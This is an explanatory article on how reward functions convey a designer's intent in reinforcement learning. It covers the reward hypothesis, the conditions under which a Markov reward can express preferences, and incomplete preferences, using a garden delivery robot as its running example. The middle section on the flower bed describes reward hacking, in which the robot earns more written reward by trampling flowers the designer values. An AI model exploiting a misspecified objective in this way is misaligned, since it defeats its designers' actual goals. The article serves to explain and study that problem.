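# Conveying a designer's intent through a reward function when the required behaviour is uncertain

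## Reward functions, requirements and what a designer may not know

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by trial and error, using numerical scores for the results of its actions. The system is called the *agent*, and everything outside it is the *environment*. The scores come from a *reward function*, a rule that gives the agent a number after each step based on what happened in that step. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to build programs that play backgammon, Go and video games, fly model helicopters and steer cars.

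The *designer*, the person who sets up the reward function, often knows what the system has to achieve but not how it should behave. For example, an office manager who wants parcels to reach the right desk can tell whether a parcel arrived but may have no view about the path it should take. A *requirement* is a condition on what the system must achieve or avoid that leaves the method open. A reward function conveys requirements well when the designer is uncertain only about the method, but designers are usually uncertain about other things too.

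### The loop of state, action and reward

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their widely used textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) describe the agent and its environment as a loop that runs in discrete time steps. At each step the agent receives the current *state*, a description of its situation, and chooses an *action*. One step later it receives a reward and enters a new state. For a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down, the state might be the latest joint angles and velocities, the actions motor voltages, and the reward +1 for each object placed. The reward is always a single number, though states and actions can be long lists of readings and commands.

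Such a loop is a *Markov decision process* if the current state and action are enough to determine the probabilities of the next state and reward, regardless of earlier history. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state rather than on the world, so the state has to include everything about the past that affects the future. If a low battery will strand a robot, the state needs to include the charge level but not how the battery ran down. Buffet, Pietquin and Weng (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning*, list all the components: the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the reward function, a discount factor and the number of decisions to make. They say the designer has to define all of these so that the best policy performs the task the designer wants.

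A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each available action, and it is what training produces. The *return* of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards possibly counted for less. How much less depends on the *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. The expected return of a policy $\pi$ is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} R_T\right]$$

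where $R_t$ is the reward after step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ stands for the average over all the runs that the policy might produce, weighted by their probability. (An average is necessary because the environment, and sometimes the policy, involves chance.) With $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts. With $\gamma = 1$ all rewards count equally, which works if every run comes to an end. If a run goes on for ever, a reward of 1 per step adds up to infinity without discounting, and to 10 with $\gamma = 0.9$.

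A reinforcement learning algorithm looks for a policy with a high $J$, so a designer who chooses a reward function and a discount factor is ranking policies. Knox builds on this in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, where he defines a good reward function as an aligned one, which ranks outcomes, and gambles between outcomes, in the same order as the people with a stake in them would. It is a separate question whether one number per step can express every goal a person might have. Sutton and Barto call the claim that it can the *reward hypothesis*.

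### Stating the result and leaving the method open

The formula for expected return doesn't refer to correct actions, so the designer only has to be able to score what happens. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) accordingly defines reinforcement learning as a way to improve performance "without needing an initial definition of 'good' behavior". It gives the example of an imaginary app that plays one video after another. A programmer could write the app's policy by hand, for example, one that shows recent videos on whatever topic the user most often watches to the end. But the user may tire of that topic and may never come across others they would have liked. A better rule would have to turn a long viewing history into a choice of next video, which would be hard for anyone to write down. With reinforcement learning, the programmer specifies a signal,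 such as total watch time, and the system learns the policy by trial and error.

Sutton and Barto advise designers to use the reward signal to convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". In chess, for example, the designer should reward only winning. If the designer also rewards capturing pieces, the agent may capture pieces and lose the game. Sutton and Barto would instead put knowledge about good play in the agent's starting policy or in its starting estimates of how promising each position is.

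An agent rewarded only on success may go a very long time without any reward, so most practitioners add rewards along the way and adjust them until the behaviour looks right. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

The line between "what" and "how" is also less sharp than the slogan suggests. For the robot arm, Sutton and Barto themselves propose a small penalty for jerky motion. If jerky motion wears out the joints or spills the contents, smoothness is part of what the designer wants achieved, even though the penalty sounds like an instruction about method. The useful test seems to be whether the designer would still care about the thing once the task was done, as they would about a worn-out joint but not a captured bishop.

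The best-known case of a good solution that nobody prescribed comes from Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four of five games against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Google put the chance that a human would have played AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game at 1 in 10,000. Google DeepMind counts the move among the program's "inventive winning moves" and quotes Lee as saying, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." No one at DeepMind had to think of move 37 to reward it, because the reward depended on who won.

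This may be only partly due to the reward, because the version of AlphaGo that faced Lee had also learned from records of human games and searched ahead during play. Lee himself found a move in the fourth game that Google rated as equally improbable, and he won that game. The final version of AlphaGo is a clearer example because it learned from scratch by playing against itself. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, describes it on Google Arts & Culture as "unconstrained by orthodox thinking".

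Go is unusually easy to specify, though. The rules define a win completely, players don't have to weigh winning against anything else, and the board is the same everywhere, so the only unknown is how to play.

### A delivery robot with two routes

An example shows what happens when more than that is undecided. A robot carries a parcel across a garden. The reward is +20 for a delivery and −1 for each step, with no discount, and the run ends when the parcel arrives. The robot can take a short route of 4 steps, for a return of 20 − 4 = 16, or a long route of 10 steps, for a return of 20 − 10 = 10.

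The designer includes a penalty per step to encourage prompt delivery of the parcel. Without it, both routes would return 20, and training would not favour the faster one. Sutton and Barto give an exercise with this same fault, in which a maze robot receives +1 for escaping and zero otherwise, and never gets any better at escaping. Discounting also favours the shorter route. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the same rewards would give returns of about 11.1 and 1.2, increasing the short route's advantage from 6 to 9.9. The choice of $\gamma$ therefore also reflects how much the designer values speed.

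The short route crosses a flower bed, and the designer counts the damage as a loss of *c*, in the same units as the reward, but the reward function does not include this loss. The *written reward* is the reward function that the designer gives to the agent. The *intended objective* is what the designer wants, including parts that the designer never stated or has not yet settled. Papers often call the intended objective the true reward and the written reward a proxy. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the designer's preferences are too complex to specify exactly, so the agent optimises an approximation of them.

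| Route | Steps | Return under the written reward | Value to the designer | Value if c = 4 | Value if c = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, across the flower bed | 4 | 16 | 16 − c | 12 | 8 |
| Long, around the flower bed | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The long route is better when *c* exceeds 6, but successful training leads to the short route whatever *c* is. If *c* is 4, the omission does no harm because the short route is still better. If *c* is 8, the omission is a *misspecification*, a difference between the written reward and the intended objective that changes how policies rank. The robot then collects more written reward by doing something the designer likes less, which is a simple case of *reward hacking*. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such behaviour as mathematically optimal and practically wrong.

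The "what, not how" principle allowed the designer to include the flowers in the reward function. A penalty for stepping on the bed looks like a rule about where to walk, but ruined flowers are a result that lasts after the parcel has arrived.

### Four things the designer may be unsure of

A designer may be uncertain about which behaviour achieves the requirement, how requirements trade off against each other, where the agent will run, and what they themselves would want on reflection. Reinforcement learning is built to deal with the first kind of uncertainty but has nothing comparable for the other three, so the four need separating, although people tend to group them all as "not knowing what to specify".

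The designer does not need to know the right behaviour, such as which route through the garden is shorter. Buffet and colleagues explain that the agent does not need to know in advance how its environment responds to its actions, since it finds out by acting. With enough trial and error, the robot will find the 4-step route. Training can fail, and the robot may settle on a slow route or never arrive, but the designer can see this from the low return.

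A designer may instead be uncertain about a trade-off. Suppose the designer knows about the flower bed and wants both prompt deliveries and intact flowers, but cannot say how many steps a trampled bed is worth. The reward function must still give trampling some penalty, and leaving the flowers out sets that penalty to zero. The designer could use an average. If *c* is equally likely to be 2 or 12, the average is 7, and a penalty of 7 reduces the return of the short route to 9 and sends the robot the long way round. This is the best single choice given what the designer knows, but it is still a guess. If *c* is actually 2, the detour lowers the true return of every delivery by 4. Training cannot correct the guess, because the robot's experience includes the penalty of 7 but no evidence about what the flowers are worth.

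An example from Knox shows how much precision this takes. A successful drive scores 10, a car that stays parked scores 0 and a crash scores −50, which puts the three outcomes in the right order. But a way of driving that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above leaving the car parked, while Knox's human stakeholder would rank it below. To reverse that, the crash penalty would have to be larger than 90. A designer may be sure that crashing is worse than staying parked and still not know whether the penalty should be 50, 90 or several thousand.

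An agent can learn some things about where it will run, but it is easy to overestimate how much this helps, because the agent learns only about features that change the written reward. If someone locks a gate on the short route, the path gets longer, the return falls, and with further training the robot will find another way. If someone plants flowers on the short route, the return stays at 16, so training gives the robot no reason to change its route. A designer who tested the robot in a paved courtyard would have found no fault with the reward function, because it is correct there, even though it is misspecified in the garden.

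Rewarding results gives some protection if the task changes or the designer is mistaken. Knox compares two reward functions for an agent that must reach a goal square on a grid. One gives −1 per step until the agent arrives. The other gives 0 for a step towards the goal and −1 for any other step. He asks what happens to the second if somebody moves the goal, or if the designer was mistaken about which steps lead there. If the designer has listed the approved steps square by square, the list is now wrong, whereas −1 per step until arrival still describes the task. However, the protection covers only results that the reward function includes, and the one for the garden leaves out flowers.

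The agent may also change the environment it operates in. Gilbert and colleagues point out that a video recommender can give creators an incentive to make attention-grabbing material, including outrage and conspiracy theories. The designer who chose watch time as the reward was considering videos made before the recommender existed.

The remaining question is what the designer would want on reflection. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) comes closest to treating this formally. It divides a designer's uncertainty by its source. *Empirical uncertainty* is ignorance about the world, such as how the environment behaves or what state it starts in. *Specification uncertainty* remains because the designer has not yet done the work of writing the correct description, though they could in principle, given enough time. In the paper's model, all uncertainty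 about preferences is specification uncertainty. On this view, the garden's owner is unsure about *c* in roughly the way that someone is unsure about a long sum they have not yet added up.

This convenient assumption is perhaps too generous, because it supposes that there is an answer to be found by reflection. The owner might think it over and conclude that the flower bed is simply off limits, in which case it was a mistake to look for a *c* at all. Or the owner might remember that the neighbours planted it, and so should have a say in the decision. Gilbert and colleagues make a similar point about neighbourhoods, cities and social media, where somebody has to reconcile people's competing interests, and not only on technical grounds. In a trade-off, the designer at least knows which things to weigh, but reflection can change what those things are.

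Training a policy well also doesn't reveal whether its reward function captures the right goal. Gilbert and colleagues remark that the goal of Twitter's users is presumably not to spend as much time as possible on the site. A recommender may score very well on time spent whether people are glad of it or come to regret it.

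## Which requirements a single reward signal can express

In 2004, Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal or purpose can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. If he is right, every requirement has a suitable reward function, even if the designer has not found it. The hypothesis is hard to test as worded because it leaves open what a goal is and what it takes to express one. Much of the later disagreement comes from different answers to those two questions.

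In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) work out what conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. They define a goal as a preference between *histories*, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories, since outcomes depend partly on chance. The designer prefers one policy to another if, from some time onwards, the designer prefers the mix of histories it produces. Bowling and colleagues then ask when a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest step, ranks policies the same way.

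### Five conditions on a goal

A single reward signal can express a designer's preferences exactly when those preferences meet five conditions. Four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice under risk.

*Completeness* requires the designer to have a view on every pair of gambles. The garden's owner must prefer a quick delivery that tramples the flower bed, prefer a slow one that spares it, or find the two equally good. Having no opinion would violate completeness.

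*Transitivity* rules out circular preferences. If the owner prefers the slow delivery to the quick one, and the quick one to no delivery, they must also prefer the slow delivery to none.

Under *independence*, giving two options the same chance of the same third outcome never changes which is better. Suppose the robot's battery is flat one day in five, and no parcel arrives on those days. An owner who prefers the long route to the short one when the battery is charged must still prefer it when both routes have that one-in-five chance of failure.

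*Continuity* means that, for any three outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. If a designer scores a quick delivery with no damage at 16, a slow delivery at 10, and an injury to a passer-by at −1,000, then a gamble between the quick delivery and the injury is exactly as good as the slow delivery when the chance of injury is about 0.6%. A larger penalty makes this chance smaller but never zero, so a designer who would not accept any chance of injury, however small, to save six steps violates continuity.

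These four conditions guarantee a *utility function* $u$, which assigns a number to each history so that the designer always prefers the gamble with the higher average $u$. The designer could then reward the agent after every step with the change in $u$. But calculating that change may require the whole history, which a Markov reward can't use.

Bowling and colleagues introduced the remaining condition, *temporal γ-indifference*. If the same step $t$ is added to the start of two histories, A and B, the designer's preference for A over B must become $\gamma(t)$ times as strong, where $\gamma(t)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the step. So the added step can weaken the preference but can't reverse it.

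For example, suppose $\gamma = 1$ and a fair coin flip determines whether the robot takes the short route, with a return of 16, or the long one, with a return of 10. Waiting one step at the gate lowers the return by 1. The average return is (15 + 10)/2 = 12.5 if the robot waits only on the short route and (16 + 9)/2 = 12.5 if it waits only on the long one, so the owner has to be indifferent about which route has the delay.

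This condition fails if the owner minds the robot trampling the flowers the first time but not the next, because the flowers are already flat. At the start, the owner wants the robot to go around the flowers. After it has trampled them once, the owner wants it to cut across. Multiplying a preference by a factor between 0 and 1 cannot reverse it.

### From preferences to a reward

Bowling and colleagues' Markov Reward Theorem connects these conditions to reinforcement learning. Preferences satisfy all five if and only if there are a reward $r(t)$ and a discount $\gamma(t)$ for each step such that

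$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the history that begins with step $t$ and continues as $h$, and the empty history has a utility of 0. The proof is short. The first four conditions give $u$. The fifth, with the empty history as B, gives $u(t \cdot h) - u(t) = \gamma(t)\,u(h)$, and calling $u(t)$ the reward for the step produces the formula.

For the robot on the short route, with no discount, the formula works backwards from the door. The last step is worth −1 + 20 = 19, the last two −1 + 19 = 18, the last three 17, and all four 16, which is the return. The preferences also fix the discount $\gamma$, so if the owner's goal is settled, an engineer is not free to adjust $\gamma$ to speed up training.

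In practice the designer holds the preferences and the agent maximises the reward, a case Bowling and colleagues treat separately. The designer has their own observations, which may contain more than the agent's. If the designer's preferences over their own histories meet the five conditions, a suitable reward exists that depends on the designer's latest observation, and the agent receives it already discounted. An owner watching from a window can therefore penalise trampling even if the robot senses only its position. The designer's observations can also include a record of the past, such as whether the flowers are already flat. With that record, the preferences of the owner who minds only the first trampling no longer break the fifth condition.

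### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) starts from behaviour instead. In its setup, a designer, Alice, decides on a task and then conveys it to a learning agent, Bob. Reward is a way to convey the task. If it also defined the task, every reward function would be right by definition, because there would be no separate task to check it against.

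Alice can define a task in three ways. She can name a set of acceptable policies, such as all those that keep off the flower bed. She can rank policies, allowing ties and leaving some pairs unranked. Or she can rank individual runs of a fixed length, which lets her say that arriving safely within thirty steps is good and reaching a halfway point within twenty is acceptable. A reward function expresses a set of acceptable policies if they all have the same expected return and every other policy has a lower one. It expresses a ranking if the returns of the policies or runs match their order.

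For all three, Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks have no Markov reward. Their main counterexample, the *entailment* type, has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. A robot that passes two houses and must ring exactly one doorbell has this task. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the rewards for ringing at each house, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ the rewards for walking past. Then

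$$(x_1 + y_2) + (y_1 + x_2) = (x_1 + x_2) + (y_1 + y_2)$$

The left side adds the returns of the two acceptable policies, and the right side adds the returns of ringing both bells and ringing neither. Since the totals are equal, the acceptable policies can't both have higher returns than the unacceptable ones. Abel and colleagues also consider a looser standard, under which acceptable policies may differ in return as long as they all have higher returns than the rest. Under this standard, a reward can express "ring at least one bell" (give 1 for each ring), but not "ring exactly one".

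In the *steady-state* counterexample, Alice accepts only the policy that would take a particular action in a state the agent never reaches. A policy that differs only in that state collects the same rewards, so no reward function can separate the two. Bowling and colleagues reply that the two policies produce identical histories, so on their definition no goal could favour either. This seems right for a fixed environment. A designer who cares what the robot would do in a state it never reaches is probably worried that it will reach that state one day, and should include that possibility in the environment. The doorbell task is a more serious problem because whether the robot should ring at the second house depends on what it did at the first, which violates temporal γ-indifference.

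To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward, and sets with less similar policies were less likely to have one. Designers don't choose acceptable policies at random, though, so these results are weak evidence of how often a Markov reward can't express a real requirement.

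Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward, or determines that none exists, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. For each acceptable policy, it computes how often the agent will take each action in each state, giving later visits less weight. It does the same for the policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. A policy's expected return is the sum of the rewards weighted by these counts, so requiring one policy to beat another gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. A linear program then looks for rewards that satisfy all the inequalities with the widest margin. If that margin is zero, no suitable reward exists.

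In a simplified version for the garden, the unknowns are the rewards for each step, for trampling and for delivery. Both routes earn the delivery reward, so it cancels out. If only the long route is acceptable, the reward for its ten steps must exceed the reward for the short route's four steps plus the trampling reward. With −1 per step, the trampling reward must be below −6, the same threshold as in the original example. The method works only if rewards can take any value. If they are limited to a few fixed values, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist.

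### One reward for several environments

A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will run in needs a reward that works in more than one. Abel and colleagues' algorithm extends to a finite list of environments with the same states and actions. It combines the inequalities from all of them and finds a single reward that satisfies them if there is one. But they also prove that there may be no single reward that works in every environment, even when each environment has a suitable reward for the task. They conclude that the designer must know precisely which environment the agent will inhabit.

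Their proof supports a weaker claim. It uses two environments. In the first, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it, and in the second these effects are swapped. The task is to take action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2. In the first environment this means staying in state 1 and leaving state 2, so state 1 needs the higher reward. In the second it means the reverse, so state 2 needs the higher reward. The proof covers only rewards that depend on the state alone, although Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for other rewards. This particular conflict disappears if the designer rewards actions, giving a reward of 1 for taking action 1 in state 1 or action 2 in state 2, and 0 otherwise. That reward works in both environments, but it tells the agent exactly what to do, so it doesn't help a designer who wanted the agent to work that out.

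### Limits on averages and dislike of risk

Many requirements set a limit, for example "deliver as fast as possible, but don't trample the bed in more than half of the runs on average". Bowling and colleagues show that goals of this kind can violate both independence and continuity. The garden example illustrates the violation of independence. The long route returns 10 and stays within the limit, while the short route returns 16 but breaks it, so the owner prefers the long route. Independence requires this preference to stay the same when each route is mixed half and half with the long route. The long route mixed with itself still returns 10, but the short route mixed with the long one returns 13 on average and tramples the bed in exactly half of the runs, which the limit allows. The owner therefore prefers the mixture that includes the short route, which violates independence.

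Continuity fails at the edge of the limit. The half-and-half mixture, at 13, is better than the long route, at 10, which is better than the short route. Continuity therefore requires some combination of the mixture and the short route to be exactly as good as the long route. None is, because adding any further chance of the short route to the mixture breaks the limit and makes it worse than the long route.

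The nearest that a single reward comes is a trampling penalty of exactly 6. Both routes then return 10, and so does every mixture of them, so training has no reason to stop at one half. (Algorithms that learn under a limit directly do exist, and a later section covers them.)

Defenders of the reward hypothesis can answer that such goals are odd. Bowling and colleagues point out that they also violate a weaker condition, that the best way to continue from a given point shouldn't depend on events that could have happened but didn't. Under such a goal, whether the robot may cross the bed today depends on how often it would have crossed in other possible versions of today. A gardener who tolerates occasional damage doesn't sound irrational, but probably means a limit on real events, such as one trampling a fortnight. A reward can express that limit if the designer includes a count of recent tramplings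 in the state.

People can also disagree about how widely independence should apply. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies it only to randomness in the environment, not to randomness in the agent's own choices. The axioms then lead to a bonus for varied behaviour, which many algorithms use. A wider version of independence rules out this bonus.

A designer's attitude to risk can also be impossible to express as a Markov reward. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive 0 or 1. The designer wants a high average return but penalises variance. Suppose the score is the average return minus 4 times the variance, and the first number is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of 0.5. Choosing the opposite of the first number always gives a total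 of 1, for a score of 1. This better policy depends on the first number. If the state doesn't record that number, no Markov reward makes the policy optimal, because every Markov reward has an optimal policy that depends on the state alone.

Bowling and colleagues trace this to temporal γ-indifference and say that a larger state solves it. A larger state does let a reward pick out the best policy, since a designer who records the first number can reward the opposite choice. But no reward can express the full ranking even then, because a variance penalty also violates independence. With the same penalty, a certain 1 scores 1, while an even chance of 1 or 2 scores 0.5. Mixing each equally with a certain 2 changes their scores to 0.5 and 1, which reverses the order.

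Another common form of risk aversion gives diminishing value to each run's total reward, for instance by taking its square root, and this satisfies independence. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that no other Markov reward can reproduce such a transformation of the total over all possible runs if the discount factor is at least 0.5. The best next gamble may depend on how much the agent has already collected. Adding the running total to the state solves the whole problem, because the designer can then reward each change in the total's square root.

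### Whether one number is enough

*Reward is Enough*, a 2021 paper by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, went beyond the reward hypothesis and proposed that maximising reward could account for intelligence in general. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object to using a single number and propose giving the agent a separate number for each objective, because maximising a fixed weighted sum of the objectives can miss some good compromises between them.

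Suppose the garden has a middle route of 8 steps that ruins half of the bed. If the penalty is proportional to the damage, the short, middle and long routes are worth 16 − *c*, 12 − *c*/2 and 10. The middle route beats the short one only if *c* is above 8, and beats the long one only if *c* is below 4. So no value of *c* makes the middle route the best, even though no other single route is at least as good on both speed and flowers.

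The example is a weaker objection to scalar reward than it looks, because the difficulty comes from the fixed weight on damage, which a single reward doesn't have to use. Tossing a coin between the short and long routes ruins half of the bed on average, as the middle route does, but has an average return of 13 instead of 12. An owner who still prefers the middle route must care about more than the averages, perhaps because a half-ruined bed will grow back and a fully ruined one won't. The designer can express that preference by setting a penalty of 12 for ruining the whole bed and 1 for ruining half of it. The short, middle and long routes then score 4, 11 and 10, so the middle route is best.

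Skalse and Abate prove a stronger result about designers who have several reward functions and rank policies by some rule applied to their expected returns. If a single Markov reward gives the same ranking, then so does a weighted sum of the original rewards. Except in degenerate cases, a single Markov reward therefore cannot express a rule that ranks policies by their worst score, counts how many targets they meet, maximises one score subject to a limit on another, or puts one objective strictly first. For example, suppose the owner puts the flowers strictly first. A trampling penalty of 100 makes the short route worth −84, which protects the flowers in this garden, but the robot will trample them in a garden where the detour takes more than 104 steps, and any larger penalty fails in some larger garden.

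Skalse and Abate's third class of tasks concerns what remains possible. "You should always be able to return to the charging point" tells the robot to stay out of places from which it couldn't return, but doesn't tell it to go back. In any one garden, the designer can list those places and penalise the robot for entering them, but Skalse and Abate object that this requires detailed knowledge of the garden, which reinforcement learning was supposed to make unnecessary. They also prove that no ordinary reward expresses such a task in every environment, unless the task doesn't really depend on the environment.

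These results depend on a demanding definition, in which a reward expresses a task only if it ranks all policies correctly. Skalse and Abate note that if a task is just one policy that picks a definite action in each state, some Markov reward always makes that policy optimal. They require a full ranking because training rarely finds the best policy, so the order of the others matters. A full ranking is the right requirement for a designer who is unsure how the agent should behave, because that designer can't name the desired policy in advance and relies on the reward to compare whatever policies training produces.

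The usual reply is to enlarge the state. Recording whether the robot has already rung a bell solves the doorbell task, and keeping a running total solves the square-root version of risk aversion. In general, if preferences meet the first four conditions, a reward that can use the whole history expresses them, so whether temporal γ-indifference holds depends mainly on whether the state contains enough information. Enlarging the state doesn't help with limits on averages, variance penalties or strict priorities, which violate the other conditions.

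A doorbell record adds only one bit, but the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length, and Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards depending on arbitrary histories are a reasonable target for learning. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) makes the related point that much of the interest in reward has been in how easily machines can compute with it, rather than how much it can express.

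### When the designer has no preference yet

Completeness is the condition that an uncertain designer is most likely to violate. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a goal must satisfy completeness to be expressed as a Markov reward. They draw on Ruth Chang's work on values that people may be unable to compare, such as happiness and justice, and ask what common unit could measure both a walk on the beach and breakfast. Theories that relax other conditions often keep this one. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026), for example, lets preferences depend on the past but still assumes that they are complete.

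The garden's owner could be unsure about the flowers in two ways. They may have a preference that they don't know, perhaps because it depends on the cost of replanting, which they haven't yet looked up. Completeness holds in this case, and averaging over the possible values of *c* makes sense, as before. Or they may know every relevant fact and still have no view on whether six steps are worth a flower bed. Then there is no correct value for the average to estimate, because the owner has not yet formed a preference.

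Having no preference also differs from indifference. If the owner were indifferent between the two routes, shortening the long one by a single step would make them prefer it. An owner with no preference may well remain undecided even after it is shortened by several steps.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, show what remains when completeness goes. They keep transitivity, independence and a slightly stronger form of continuity, and assume that the set of outcomes is compact, which holds for any finite set. Preferences then correspond to a set $U$ of utility functions instead of one, and the designer finds gamble $p$ at least as good as gamble $q$ exactly when

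$$\mathbb{E}_p[u] \ge \mathbb{E}_q[u] \quad \text{for every } u \text{ in } U$$

If the functions in $U$ rank two gambles differently, the designer has no preference between them. The set is unique except for changes that don't affect the preferences, such as rescaling the functions, adding constants to them or including weighted sums of functions already in the set.

Suppose the owner is sure only that the penalty *c* for a trampled bed is between 0 and 30. Each value of *c* gives one utility function. Because the returns are linear in *c*, checking *c* = 0 and *c* = 30 is enough.

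| Option | Value if c = 0 | Value if c = 30 | Compared with the long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long route, 10 steps | 10 | 10 | – |
| Short route, always tramples | 16 | −14 | No preference |
| Short route, tramples one time in ten | 16 | 13 | Better |
| Detour of 12 steps | 8 | 8 | Worse |
| No delivery | 0 | 0 | Worse |

So the owner can rule out the detour and approve a more careful robot without deciding what the flowers are worth. The short route stays unranked even if the long one takes 9 steps instead of 10, because 11 still lies between −14 and 16.

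If the designer picks one value, say the midpoint of 15, the short route is worth 1 and the long route wins. This reward is consistent with every ranking in the table, but it adds a preference that the owner doesn't have. Maximising a single well-chosen utility leads to an option that the designer would not reject, but nobody can recover the original preferences from that utility. An earlier draft of Dubra and colleagues' *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2002) discusses this loss. A single reward may be good enough if the owner only needs one acceptable route, but not if the robot ought to ask before it crosses the bed, because the reward no longer shows that the question was open.

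Some values of *c* also fail to express preferences that the owner does have. A short route that tramples one time in five is worth 16 − *c*/5, which is 10 when *c* is 30 and more than 10 for every other *c* in the range. The owner therefore prefers it to the long route, which is worth 10, but a reward with *c* set to 30 scores the two equally. Evren (2014), in *Scalarization methods and expected multi-utility representations*, notes that the sets in Dubra and colleagues' theorem typically contain some functions with this fault, and describes which preferences avoid it.

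The owner may also be vague about probabilities, such as how often the robot will slip into the bed. Nau extends the approach to this case in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*. Under a further condition, the designer's preferences correspond to a set of pairs, each consisting of a probability distribution and a utility function.

Keeping several rewards also makes it easier for the owner to decide later how to weight them. Vamplew and colleagues observe that an agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt almost at once when the weights change, whereas an agent that has seen only a combined reward has to learn again. A robot that has learned step counts and tramplings separately can switch routes as soon as the owner settles on a value of *c*. How the agent should act before the owner chooses is a planning problem discussed later.

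### Finding a reward that exists

None of these theorems shows that a designer can find the right reward. Abel and colleagues' algorithm needs a complete description of the environment and a definition of the task in terms of policies or runs. A garden of 50 squares with four possible moves on each allows $4^{50}$ policies, or about $10^{30}$. The designer needn't list them all but must know which ones are acceptable, and designers usually use reinforcement learning because they don't know this.

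Bowling and colleagues' proof also includes an algorithm that builds the reward and the discount from the designer's preferences. It sorts very short histories from worst to best, then finds, for each one, a gamble the designer considers exactly as good. For the same garden, this means about 400 histories and roughly 3,500 comparisons just to sort them. Nobody would have thought about many of these comparisons, such as whether walking into a particular wall twice is worse than a 3% chance of a trampled bed.

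The answers would also have to be consistent. Psychologists have shown that people's choices often depart from the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Bowling and colleagues accept this, but argue that it concerns how people behave, not whether they can express their goals rationally. Their algorithm would still depend on people's answers. If an owner preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, or gave different break-even points on different days, no Markov reward would match all the answers, and the theorem doesn't determine which one to change.

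## How designers write rewards and where they go wrong

Few designers derive a reward from comparisons between histories. Most choose some events that seem good or bad, give each a number, train an agent and change the numbers if they dislike the result. This goes wrong partly because the reward has to both define success, by ranking policies, and guide learning, by giving the agent feedback on its progress. A reward given only for delivery may define success well but guide learning badly, since an untrained robot hardly ever receives it.

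Designers add rewards for things they don't want for their own sake, such as getting closer to the door. This is *reward shaping*, which is meant to make learning faster without changing what counts as success. Sutton and Barto advise against rewarding the "how" in their textbook, but Booth and colleagues point out that one of the book's agents receives a similar reward, a bonus that grows with the time since it last tried an action.

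### Choosing the reward whose agent does best

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separate the two jobs completely. Success is defined by a *fitness function* $F$, which scores the agent's whole history, and the reward is only a means of producing a history with a high score. The reward design problem is then to find

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[F(h)\right]$$

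where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards the designer could use and $h$ is the history that results when the agent learns from reward $r$ in an environment drawn at random from those the designer cares about. The history includes the agent's clumsy early attempts, so a reward that speeds up learning can beat one that describes success more exactly.

Singh and colleagues tested reward functions on a 6×6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Eating removes hunger for one step. Drinking removes thirst, which then returns with probability 0.1 at each step. Fitness is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry, so water has no value in itself. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps, each assigning a number to every combination of hunger and thirst.

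The best reward gave the agent −0.05 when it was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when only hungry, 1.0 when only thirsty and 0.5 when neither. Many rewards outperformed the best one based on hunger alone, and all of them penalised thirst while the agent was hungry. Fitness depended heavily on the size of this penalty and peaked at 0.04. Rewards that made drinking too attractive led the agent to drink enough but eat too little.

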